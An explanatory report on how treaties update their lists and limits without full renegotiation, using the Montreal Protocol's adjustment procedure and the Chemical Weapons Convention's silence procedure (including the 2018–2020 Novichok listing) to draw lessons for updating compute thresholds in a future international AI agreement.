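# Simplified amendment procedures and technical bodies for updating international agreements, and their use for AI

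## Why treaties are slow to change and what a faster procedure consists of

A simplified amendment procedure lets a treaty's member states change its limits, lists or definitions without negotiating and ratifying a new text. Treaties on ozone-depleting chemicals, chemical weapons, migratory birds and vehicle parts all contain one. The procedures differ mainly in how many states have to agree and in what happens to a state that does not. Many also use a technical body, which is a panel, secretariat or commission that states task with assessing, proposing or making updates. These procedures matter for artificial intelligence because an international agreement on the most advanced systems would probably depend on numbers and definitions that go out of date quickly.

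### The ordinary route

An amendment changes a treaty's main text. States must make it with the same formalities as the original treaty, according to *Environmental Governance*, a glossary entry on the United Nations portal InforMEA. Those formalities cause much of the delay in changing treaties.

The 1985 convention on protecting the ozone layer has a fairly typical amendment article. The United Nations reprinted it in its 2003 handbook on final clauses, the articles that govern how a treaty takes effect and how it can be changed. Any party may propose an amendment, and the secretariat must send the text to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties first try to reach consensus, which any one of them can block by objecting. If they fail, three fourths of the parties present and voting can adopt the text.

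Adoption settles an amendment's wording but does not yet bind any state. Each government then decides whether to ratify it, the formal act by which a state agrees to be bound, and in many countries this requires a vote in parliament. The amendment enters into force ninety days after three fourths of the parties have ratified or otherwise accepted it, and it applies only to parties that have accepted it.

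Ratification can take years even when the change is small. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child agreed to enlarge its expert committee from ten members to eighteen. The amendment entered into force in November 2002, when two thirds of the parties had accepted it.

How a treaty counts its parties can further delay an amendment. Many treaties require acceptance by two thirds of the parties but do not say on what date to count them. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official records of these treaties, then uses the membership at the time of acceptance, which the handbook calls the "moving target" approach. If a treaty has 90 parties when they adopt an amendment, 60 acceptances would be enough. If another 30 states join before 60 have accepted, the amendment needs 80.

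### One treaty, several versions

Even a successful amendment may not bind every party to the treaty. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, concluded in 1969, supplies default rules for treaties between states, and its Article 40 covers the amendment of treaties with many parties. Every party has the right to take part in deciding on a proposal and in negotiating the result, but under paragraph 4 the amending agreement does not bind a party that does not join it. This follows from the principle of consent. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. An amending agreement is itself a new treaty, so a party that does not join it is in much the same position as an outside state.

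Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 100 and an amendment lowers it to 80. States A and B ratify the amendment, but C does not. The limit is now 80 between A and B but still 100 between A and C, because Article 30 applies whichever treaty both states have joined. If D joins a year later and expresses no other intention, it owes 80 to A and B but only 100 to C. This arrangement works tolerably well for obligations that states owe each other individually, such as tariffs. It works poorly for a limit on what a state does at home, since A cannot hold the same factories to 80 for B and 100 for C. In practice A keeps to 80, and C benefits from the looser limit.

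The parties to the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants are bound by very different lists of substances. The original 2001 list had 12, and the parties later added 20 more. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) reports that Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China eleven. For the children's rights committee, a strict reading would have led to the absurd result of a committee with ten members for some states and eighteen for others. The parties sensibly treated the amendment as binding on everyone, but it is hard to imagine states accepting a limit on their industries or weapons in the same way.

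Drafters can avoid the split by making amendments bind all parties, but states usually want something in return, such as the power to block an amendment. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, a single negative vote prevents the adoption of an amendment to the main text. An adopted amendment applies to every party once all the states that voted for it have ratified it. Amendments to the UN Charter also bind all members once two thirds of them have ratified, including the five permanent members of the Security Council.

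### Principles in the text, detail in an annex

The usual remedy is to divide the treaty into a main text and an annex, which some treaties call a schedule. The main text contains the principles and basic obligations, which states expect to keep for decades. The annex contains the lists, limits and technical detail, and the parties can often amend it by an easier procedure.

States limit what the faster procedure can change. Under the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on trade in hazardous chemicals, annexes may contain only procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, has a similar restriction on any annex added after its entry into force, and the parties can adopt and change such annexes without ratification. But the protocol's two original annexes, A and B, can be changed only through the ordinary amendment procedure. Annex B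 contains the emission targets of individual countries, and a change to it also requires the written consent of the country concerned. Putting a number in an annex therefore does not guarantee that it will be easy to change. If the number is a state's main commitment, the state will want a veto over it wherever it appears in the treaty.

There is some evidence that including an amendment procedure in a treaty leads states to amend it more often. Bélanger and Morin examined 691 multilateral environmental agreements and found 491 amendment procedures in them, counting those for annexes. States had amended the agreements that contained a procedure 1.42 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those without one. Part of that gap may arise because negotiators have more reason to include a procedure in a treaty they expect to change. Having a procedure also does not guarantee speed, since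 more than half of those in the survey gave every state a veto over adoption.

### Six parts of an update procedure

Any fast procedure has to settle six matters, the first of which is what triggers an update. Often the trigger is a government proposing a change, and some treaties limit when a government can do so. Under the 2000 protocol on human trafficking, for example, no state could propose an amendment until the protocol had been in force for five years. Drafters can instead choose a fixed review date or a finding by experts as the trigger, so that an update does not depend on a government noticing the problem and caring enough to raise it.

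Most treaties let any party propose an amendment, though some limit which proposals are allowed. The annex to the 1999 convention on terrorism financing, for example, is a list of other treaties. A state may propose adding a treaty only if that treaty is open to all states, is in force and has been joined by at least 22 of the convention's parties. The depositary, the office that keeps the convention's records, forwards only the proposals that meet these conditions.

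Someone has to evaluate a proposed change, and the evaluator can have more influence than that title suggests. For technical changes under the test-ban treaty, the head of the treaty organisation has 60 days to work out the consequences. An Executive Council of member states then has 90 days to recommend approving or rejecting the change, and its recommendation takes effect if no party objects within another 90 days. The council also examines whether the change is really technical. If there is a dispute, the full conference of the parties decides both that question and the proposal itself.

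The fourth matter is the decision rule, which sets how much agreement a change needs. It affects the outcome most, and the ten-state example below illustrates it.

Once a change is decided, there is a delay before it takes effect so that governments can pass any laws they need. The delay is 90 days for the annexes of an agreement on African-Eurasian migratory waterbirds, six months for any new annex to the Kyoto Protocol and a year for most annexes under the Rotterdam Convention. The test-ban treaty allows 180 days, which brings its whole technical procedure to roughly a year if everyone uses the full time. The update lag runs from the event that makes a term out of date to the day the corrected term applies, so it also includes any months that pass before someone makes a proposal.

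The last element is a way out for a state that disagrees. The most common form is the opt-out, a right to stay in the agreement while refusing one particular change. UNECE (2006), the UN's economic commission for Europe, described this form in a paper on amendment procedures. The change takes effect for all parties after a certain period, except those that have notified the depositary that they cannot accept it. The waterbird agreement sets out a decision rule, a delay and an opt-out in one sentence, reproduced in the IEA Database's *Amendment of Annexes 2 and 3 and Table 1*. Two thirds of the parties present and voting adopt the change, and it enters into force on the ninetieth day for all parties except those that have entered a reservation. Without an opt-out, a dissenting state must either comply or leave the whole treaty. States rarely agree to that, and Bélanger and Morin found only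 30 procedures, about 6 percent, that combined majority decisions with no right to opt out.

### Four decision rules and one example

A **qualified majority vote** requires a fixed share of votes above half, often two thirds. In its strict form, the result also binds the minority. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is the leading example.

Under a **silence procedure**, a proposal is approved for everyone unless a state objects before a deadline. States use it for the chemical lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The procedure can be quick. Under a 1958 agreement on vehicle parts, the parties had three months to object to a new technical standard, which applied two months later if nobody did. But under the 1971 convention on psychotropic drugs, the parties have eighteen months to object to an amendment.

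Under **tacit acceptance**, a change adopted by a meeting or a body binds each state that does not object in time, and it fails only if many object. The terrorism financing convention applies a similar rule only to adoption. An addition to its annex counts as adopted unless one third of the parties object within 180 days, but it still needs 22 ratifications and binds only the states that ratify.

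**Consensus** is the hardest of the four to reach, but a decision made this way can take effect quickly. Parties to the Rotterdam Convention need consensus to add a chemical to its main list. The addition then applies to all of them, without ratification, from a date they set in the decision.

Some parties to an invented treaty with ten parties want to cut its limit from 100 to 80. In the first case one state objects, and in the second four do. In this example, a vote needs two thirds of all parties, or seven. Tacit acceptance here means that a simple majority adopts the change and objections from one third of the parties, or four, defeat it. The first row gives the ordinary route for comparison.

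| Rule | One state objects | Four states object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment, in force after seven ratifications | 80 for up to nine states, once they have ratified; 100 for the rest | 100 for all ten |
| Qualified majority vote | 80 for all ten, including the objector | 100 for all ten |
| Silence procedure | 100 for all ten | 100 for all ten |
| Tacit acceptance | 80 for nine states, 100 for the objector | 100 for all ten |
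| Consensus | 100 for all ten | 100 for all ten |

With four objectors, every rule gives the same result only because of the numbers chosen. If the treaty required objections from half the parties to defeat a change, tacit acceptance would put six states at 80 and leave four at 100. Bélanger and Morin suggest measuring this kind of division by counting pairs of states. Both states would have accepted the new limit in only 15 of the 45 pairs, so the treaty would be badly divided. The result of a vote depends just as much on drafting. If the treaty counts only parties that are present and cast a vote, and one of the four objectors abstains, the cut gets six votes out of nine, exactly two thirds, and binds all ten states, including the four that did not want it.

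The silence procedure and consensus look identical in the table because a single objector can stop either. In practice, consensus normally requires a meeting, while a silence procedure can run by post, and states must object in writing by a deadline.

The table also leaves out governments that do nothing, and real treaties usually have some. If nobody opposes the cut but three of the ten governments never act on it, the ordinary route brings the new limit into force for the seven states that ratify, and the other three stay at 100 until they act. Under a silence procedure or tacit acceptance, all ten move to 80 once the deadline and the delay have passed. Much of the speed of these two rules comes from counting inaction as acceptance, which places very little burden on willing states.

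### Why an AI agreement would need one

An agreement on advanced AI would run into these problems early. Governments can measure the computation used to train an AI model in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is a limit on the FLOP used to train a model, above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report the training run or a ban on it. The threshold is a proxy for what the model can do, but it becomes less accurate as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. A figure that covers the dangerous models when the agreement is signed may miss some of them before parliaments have finished ratifying it. The existing treaty on AI, a Council of Europe (2024) convention on AI and human rights, opened for signature in September 2024. An amendment to it takes effect only thirty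 days after every party has accepted the change. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed one, from the European Union. If a convention with the same amendment clause had a compute threshold in its main text, any single party could block a new figure by never replying.

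## Binding adjustments by vote under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its 198 parties can change the limits on a listed chemical by a decision called an adjustment, which binds all of them without ratification, and none can opt out. A party cannot block a new limit by never replying, or by objecting if enough other parties vote for it.

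### From assessment to binding limit

Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties can change how much of a substance countries may produce and consume, and by when. They can also correct its ozone-depleting potential, which measures the damage a tonne of the substance does compared with a tonne of a standard CFC. They base these changes on reviews of the control measures, which Article 6 requires at least every four years. The reviews consider new scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, most of it from the protocol's own expert panels. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), more than 500 scientists and other experts contributed to the review on which governments based the 1990 negotiations.

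The next steps resemble those for amending the 1985 ozone convention. The parties receive six months' notice of a proposal and then make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they may vote as a last resort, and two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change if they also meet a further condition explained below.

The depositary, the UN Secretary-General, then notifies every party. Under Article 2(9), reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision binds all parties and enters into force six months after the notification, unless the parties chose another date. An outvoted government therefore has at least a year between receiving a proposal and having to comply with it.

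DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, observes that the adjustment procedure avoids both standard approaches in environmental treaties, which are to wait for ratifications or to let a commission make rules that states can opt out of. She found it astonishing that scholars had written so little about the procedure.

### Who can block a change

In the original 1987 text, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. The 1990 London amendment, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), replaced that condition. The two-thirds majority must now include a majority of the developing countries present and voting and a majority of the other parties present and voting. "Developing countries" here means those covered by Article 5 of the protocol, which used less than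 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled substances per person each year. The article gave them ten extra years to comply.

Suppose a treaty has 60 parties, 36 industrialised and 24 developing, and all of them vote. A two-thirds majority is 40 votes. If all 36 industrialised countries and four developing ones support a cut that the other 20 oppose, it passes under the 1987 rule as long as the 40 account for at least half of consumption. It fails under the London rule because only four of the 24 developing countries support it. If instead 57 parties support a cut and the three opposed are industrialised countries that account for 55 percent of consumption, those three can block it under the 1987 rule but not under the London rule.

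The consumption test protected the largest users of the chemicals, who would have borne most of the cost of a cut. The double majority protects developing and industrialised countries from each other, but gives no single state a veto, however large its industry. DeSombre similarly writes that the London change made it easier to set policy without the consent of some important actors.

The 1987 negotiators also made one cut harder to cancel than to deepen. The original text, reprinted in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), required parties to cut their CFC consumption to half its 1986 level unless they voted otherwise. Cancelling the cut required two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of consumption. Deepening it required the same share of votes, but from parties representing only half of consumption.

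### Adjustments and amendments

An adjustment can only change the controls on substances that the protocol already lists. Adding a substance or changing the treaty's institutions or voting rule requires an amendment, and therefore ratification.

The parties have often used both routes at the same meeting. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists decisions from seven different years, and its *Amendments* covers the five amendments. The table combines these with a history in *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that covers environmental negotiations. The table mentions two families of substitute chemicals. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced CFCs in many uses and do less damage to the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced HCFCs and do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse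 gases.

| Year | Main changes by adjustment | Main changes by amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Faster cuts in CFCs and halons, which are used in fire extinguishers | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform; the Multilateral Fund; the double majority |
| 1992 | CFC phase-out in industrialised countries by 1996 | HCFCs, methyl bromide and a group of bromine compounds |
| 1995 | Lower HCFC cap; methyl bromide phase-out in industrialised countries by 2010 | None |
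| 1997 | Methyl bromide phase-out moved forward to 2005 | Licences for imports and exports |
| 1999 | Limits on production to supply developing countries | Bromochloromethane; more controls on HCFCs |
| 2007 | Faster HCFC phase-out | None |
| 2016 | None | HFCs |
| 2018 | A few remaining uses of HCFCs, such as fire protection | None |

The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by 1999, and two rounds of adjustments changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996. The parties needed an amendment to bring methyl bromide, a fumigant, under the treaty in 1992. After that they needed only adjustments, which they used in 1995 to set an end date and in 1997 to bring it forward five years.

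Adjustments take effect much faster than amendments gain ratifications. The 1990 adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after the parties adopted them, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The 1997 round took less than nine months, going by the dates in *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment by the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* (1997). By DeSombre's count, only 136 of the protocol's 170 parties had ratified the 1990 London Amendment by September 1999, and only 99 had ratified the 1992 Copenhagen Amendment. These two amendments and those of 1997 and 1999 have since become nearly universal, with 197 ratifications each.

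### Two changes to the HCFC limits

The 1995 change to the HCFC cap was small. Article 2F of the protocol limited an industrialised country's yearly HCFC consumption to its 1989 HCFC consumption plus a percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption, both weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The adjustment lowered the percentage from 3.1 to 2.8. For a hypothetical country that consumed 10,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 200 of HCFCs in 1989, the cap fell from 510 tonnes to 480, a cut of about 6 percent. The limits at later steps of the phase-out were percentages of the same sum, so they fell too.

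The UN's notice to governments, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), gives the dates for the lower cap. The parties adopted it in Vienna on 7 December 1995, so the secretariat had to circulate the proposal by early June. The UN notified governments on 5 February 1996, and the cap took effect on 5 August. The process took about fourteen months from the last permissible date for the proposal, and the treaty's waiting periods account for twelve of them. At the Vienna meeting, the parties also corrected the ozone-depleting potential of methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6, so that 100 tonnes counted as 60 weighted tonnes instead of 70. They set that correction to take effect on 1 January 1997.

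The new cap applied only to parties that had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, which brought HCFCs under the protocol, although the notice describes the cap as entering into force for all parties. States that had not ratified the amendment had no HCFC cap to lower. In September 1999, three years after the adjustment took effect, 71 of the 170 parties had still not ratified the amendment. An adjustment can bind a state that votes against it, but only if the state has already accepted controls on the substance.

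In 2007 the parties made a much bigger change. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995) had required developing countries to freeze their HCFC consumption at its 2015 level from 2016 and end it by 2040. The 2007 adjustment moved the phase-out to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing refrigerators and air conditioners already in use by then. From 2030 to 2040, the allowance averages 2.5 percent a year of the country's 2009–2010 level.

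Suppose a developing country consumed 1,000 tonnes a year in 2009, 2010 and 2015. The old schedule would have allowed it up to 10,000 tonnes over the ten years from the start of 2030, whereas the new one allows it 250 tonnes, and only for servicing. A government that expected a freeze at the 2015 level also had some reason to let consumption grow until then, since every extra tonne would have raised its allowance for the next 24 years. Basing the limit on 2009 and 2010 consumption instead ended that incentive much earlier. No parliament had to ratify these changes, although they affected the cooling industry of every developing country that had accepted controls on HCFCs.

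### The Kigali Amendment

The parties had to take the slower route for HFCs because the protocol did not list them. HFCs were also the first chemicals the parties added to the treaty that did not threaten the ozone layer. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes seven years of negotiations, which ended on 15 October 2016 after an all-night session in Kigali, Rwanda. HFC consumption was then growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, fast enough to double in roughly five to seven years.

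The amendment needed 20 ratifications and had them by late 2017, but did not enter into force until 1 January 2019. It commits industrialised countries to cut HFC production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036. Developing countries must make cuts of 80 percent by 2045 or 85 percent by 2047, depending on their group. By 18 November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), which left 22 outside the amendment after ten years. An adjustment adopted at the same meeting would probably have bound all parties by the middle of 2017.

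Late ratification also causes practical problems. The amendment took effect for Azerbaijan only in 2026, seven years after the first controls on industrialised countries began. In July its delegates asked the other parties to consider how the schedule should apply to the country. The protocol's technology panel has had to estimate future costs without knowing which of the remaining developing countries will join. It assumed that all of them would, and acknowledged that this was optimistic.

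Now that HFCs are on the list, the parties can tighten the limits by adjustment, but they have not done so yet. The Ozone Secretariat's list of adjustments ends in 2018, and its summary of the parties' November 2026 meeting, which adopted 22 decisions, includes no adjustment. The closest the parties have come to an adjustment since 2018 was in July 2025, when delegates discussed the 2.5 percent servicing allowance for HCFCs. They agreed to keep it and saw no need for a formal decision. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed a study of nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance outside the protocol's controls, but withdrew the proposal for more consultation among African states. Controlling nitrous oxide would require another amendment rather than an adjustment.

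### A vote nobody has called

The parties adopted all seven rounds of adjustments by consensus, and as of July 2026 they had never voted on anything else either. They came close to a vote that month over the membership of the committee that deals with non-compliance. The Eastern European group had failed to agree on a nominee in November 2025, and the committee could not meet without its full membership. The protocol's executive secretary expressed hope that an extraordinary meeting would not have to resort to a vote. After negotiations that delayed the start of the meeting by almost an hour, the group settled on Azerbaijan, and the meeting approved all the new members by acclamation.

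A common argument for a voting rule is that it makes consensus easier even if nobody uses it. A government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to trade its agreement for a concession, such as a later deadline, while the others still want its support. Under pure consensus, the same government can hold out. The argument is plausible, and the July episode fits it, since eight months of deadlock ended as a vote approached. But the parties had to fill a seat, and the committee's inability to work also put pressure on them. Most decisions about limits lack that pressure, because governments can leave the old figure in place for another year.

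There is also evidence that the threat of a vote is weak. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026) reports that delegates "breathed a sigh of relief" at avoiding a vote. If the majority dislikes voting as much as the minority does, a holdout has less to fear. In November 2026 the parties could not agree on new atmospheric monitoring arrangements or measures against illegal trade, and left both undecided.

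The HFC negotiations do not settle whether the possibility of a vote speeds up adjustments. The parties talked for seven years, although they could have adopted that amendment by a two-thirds majority too. But an outvoted state can escape an amendment by declining to ratify it, so a majority gains much less from forcing one through. The slow talks are therefore consistent with the vote speeding up adjustments, but they are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that limits on a new family of chemicals are harder to agree on than faster cuts in an old one. The parties have made very large adjustments without anyone calling a vote, but it is impossible to tell from the record how many of those they would have made under a rule of pure consensus.

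### What the procedure depends on

The ozone treaty had several advantages that other treaties might lack. The most important was probably that industry had substitutes, or could see how to develop them. DeSombre traces this partly to American regulation, which restricted some uses of CFCs before any international limits existed and pushed companies to look for alternatives. DuPont, a major CFC manufacturer, and the industry's lobbying group joined the call for international rules. American companies did not want to bear costs that their foreign competitors avoided, and the makers of substitutes stood to gain markets abroad. DeSombre, who calls the protocol's success "remarkably particular", also notes that the chemicals were specific, man-made and fairly limited in their uses.

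A fast procedure for voting on deadlines does not achieve much without substitutes for the chemicals being phased out. Halon 1301, a fire suppressant, is still used in aircraft engines and cargo compartments. The protocol's fire experts expect the remaining supply to run out around 2035, give or take four years, but aircraft designs now in production will rely on it for at least another 50 years.

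Substitutes and industry support help explain why the parties wanted tighter limits, but not why a government that lost a vote would stay in the treaty and comply. The limits on trade with states outside the protocol bear more directly on that question. From 1990 the parties banned imports of the original controlled substances from those states, and from 1993 they banned exports to them. An outside state could avoid the bans only by showing that it fully complied with the controls. A state that left to avoid an adjustment would therefore lose its trade in the chemicals with the parties or have to follow the rules from outside. Under the London Amendment, a state that has not accepted the controls on a substance counts as an outsider for trade in that substance, which gives governments a reason to ratify amendments as well. An AI agreement that copied the voting rule without a comparable penalty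 for leaving would let an outvoted state avoid the decision by withdrawing.

The protocol also offers developing countries compensation. The Multilateral Fund, which the parties set up in 1990 with money mainly from industrialised countries, pays the agreed extra costs of compliance. Article 5 states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this money and on access to technology. If the support is inadequate, a developing country can notify the secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations despite taking all practicable steps. The parties must then consider the case at their next meeting, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against that country until they decide what to do. The adjustment procedure has no formal opt-out, but this provision amounts to a partial one for developing countries that can show a lack of support.

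The effects of these conditions are hard to separate or rank exactly, because almost all of them were in place by the time the parties made their first adjustments in 1990. But the voting procedure seems to depend most on the trade limits and the fund, since they give a state that loses a vote a reason to stay in the protocol.

In 2000 DeSombre thought that large developing countries might refuse to phase out the chemicals once their extra time ran out. That has not happened, and the parties have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, by the secretariat's figures. But in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years, and $335 million of the new total is unspent money from earlier years. The technology panel's latest estimate of the need, reported by allAfrica, was between $1.23 billion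 and $1.69 billion. Donor governments had argued in July that such estimates were inflated and that the last round had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and the large carryover is some evidence for their view. If they are wrong, the shortfall will come just as developing countries approach the 2030 deadline for HCFCs, and some of those countries may be the first to test how far their obligation to comply depends on the promised funding.

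## Approval by silence for the Chemical Weapons Convention schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. A proposal to add a chemical to the treaty's lists, called schedules, can be approved by silence, meaning that no party objects within 90 days. An approved change binds every party, as an adjustment does under the Montreal Protocol. The parties have changed the schedules only once, to add the nerve agents known as Novichoks and one other group of chemicals. Objections from two parties delayed that change by about eight months.

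### Three lists and a general ban

The schedules determine which chemicals governments have to declare and which sites inspectors visit. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, carries out the inspections. Schedule 1 contains the chemicals of greatest concern, such as sarin, which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. The schedules also include precursors, the ingredients for making toxic chemicals.

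A chemical can qualify for Schedule 1 even if nobody has used it as a weapon. One criterion listed in *Annexure on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), is that the chemical has comparable properties to one already on Schedule 1 and a closely related structure.

The duties are strictest for Schedule 1. Beyond very small amounts, a state may work with these chemicals only at one small-scale facility, one facility for research on protection against chemical weapons, and others for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), the state must describe a new facility at least 180 days before it opens. It must report each year's work within 90 days after the year ends, and its plans for the next year at least 90 days before that year begins. It must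 also notify the OPCW of transfers to other parties and accept inspections.

Article II of the treaty defines the chemical weapons it bans. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* (2019) states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Under the Article II definition, which specialists call the general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or law enforcement, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules and water companies use it as a disinfectant, but a bomb filled with it is a chemical weapon.

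Adding a chemical to a schedule therefore changes what states must declare and what inspectors look for, but not what is legal to use as a weapon. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, does not limit production of unlisted chemicals. An out-of-date list does less harm under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and governments may find it easier to let a new entry take effect without objecting when they have already accepted the ban on chemical weapons.

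### The procedure and its deadlines

The rules are in paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party can propose a change to the schedules. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, sends the proposal to all parties and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, must recommend adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal, so the two periods overlap.

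If the Council recommends adoption, the parties have 90 days from receiving the recommendation to object. If none does, the change is approved. The Director-General notifies the parties, and the change takes effect for all of them 180 days later unless the Council recommends a different period. The process takes about 360 days if everyone uses the full time: 90 for the Council, 90 for objections and 180 before entry into force. The 1996 test-ban treaty uses almost the same sequence for technical changes, and some draft agreements on AI have borrowed from it.

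Silence can also defeat a proposal. If the Council recommends rejection, the proposal fails unless a party objects within the 90 days.

In either case, an objection sends the proposal to the Conference of the States Parties, in which every party has a seat, for a decision at its next session. The treaty classes this decision as a matter of substance, so Article VIII requires the Conference to try for consensus first. If there is still no consensus after a 24-hour deferral, two thirds of the parties present and voting can decide. The convention thus combines a silence procedure with a qualified majority vote. In the earlier example of a ten-state treaty, where one objection kept the old limit in place for everyone, the convention's rules would instead send the decision to a meeting, where seven of the ten states could adopt the new limit for all ten.

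Under paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article XV, a single state has far more power over an amendment to the main text. The parties consider an amendment only if at least a third of them (65 of 193) support doing so within 30 days of its circulation. At a special conference, a majority of all parties (at least 97) must then vote in favour and none may vote against. Every state that voted in favour must also ratify the amendment before it takes effect, so any of them could still block it by failing to ratify.

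The drafters limited what could go through the faster route. All changes to the schedules use it, so states gave up their veto over the list of chemicals. Changes to other annexes qualify only if they concern administrative or technical matters. States kept their veto over the rules on challenge inspections, which are excluded from the faster route. These are the most intrusive form of inspection, in which one party can demand an inspection of a site in another at short notice.

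### The Novichok listing

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The British government accused Russia, which denied involvement. Kelle, who was a policy officer at the OPCW during these events, gives the fullest account of what followed in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022). Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the British identification of the chemical in April. It was one of the Novichoks, a group of agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed during the Cold War, and it was not on the schedules. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had considered reports of such agents in 2011 but could not verify them. On 30 June a second exposure to the chemical, in nearby Amesbury, led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, a British woman.

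Governments raised the idea of changing the schedules within weeks of the attack. Guatemala asked on 4 April whether the incident might lead to the use of Article XV. Two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General prepare a draft decision on changes. But only a party can start the procedure, and Kelle writes that the governments calling for action did not fully appreciate this. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made the first formal proposal on 16 October, more than seven months after the attack.

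The table combines Kelle's account with dates from the OPCW's guidance and from the two decisions that ended the process, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The correct date of entry into force is 7 June 2020, as given in the OPCW's guidance, because it is exactly 180 days after the Director-General notified the parties. Kelle gives the date as 20 June.

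| Date | Event | Days since the joint proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | −226 |
| 16 October 2018 | Joint US, Canadian and Dutch proposal | 0 |
| 29 November 2018 | Rival Russian proposal | 44 |
| 14 December 2018 | Director-General's evaluation of the joint proposal | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | Council recommends adopting the joint proposal | 90 |
| 25 February 2019 | Council votes to reject the Russian proposal | 132 |
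| 9 April 2019 | Russia and Burundi object | 175 |
| 24 September 2019 | Russia submits a modified proposal | 343 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts both proposals | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | Director-General notifies the parties | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | New entries take effect | 600 |

The joint proposal described two broad families of molecules, which Kelle estimates include about 300 billion possible structures, even without some of the variants. Russia's five-part package was much narrower on Novichoks. Two parts covered only seven chemicals in total, all of which the joint proposal also covered. The other three parts covered one more Novichok, a group of toxic carbamates that had appeared in US Army patents in the 1980s, and a group of 14 substances that the Director-General found did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

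The Council adopted its recommendation on the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not oppose it. Its diplomats argued that some chemicals in the two families might not be very toxic, and that the families might leave out other agents. In February the Council voted down the Russian package, largely because of the 14 substances. On 9 April, about five days before the objection period ended, Russia objected to the approval of the joint proposal. Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package, so both proposals went to the Conference.

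Russia dropped the 14 substances. It also wanted to merge the two proposals into one, but the sponsors of the joint proposal did not agree, so the Conference had to take two decisions. It adopted both by consensus with a single strike of the gavel. The proceedings lasted only seconds and ended in applause, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). The decisions added four entries to Schedule 1, three for Novichoks and one for the carbamates.

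### How long the listing took

The joint proposal took 600 days from submission to entry into force. If nobody had objected, the objection period would have ended on 14 April 2019, and the new entries could have taken effect on 11 October 2019, 360 days after submission. The objection delayed them by 240 days, most of which the parties spent waiting for the Conference's regular session in November.

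The length of that wait depends on the date of the objection. An objection in October might have meant a wait of only a few weeks, while one in December could have meant almost a year. The parties could probably have shortened the wait by calling a special session, like the one in June 2018 that gave the OPCW the task of identifying who had used chemical weapons. But Russia and the sponsors of the joint proposal were still negotiating in the summer of 2019, so an earlier session might have taken place before they reached a deal.

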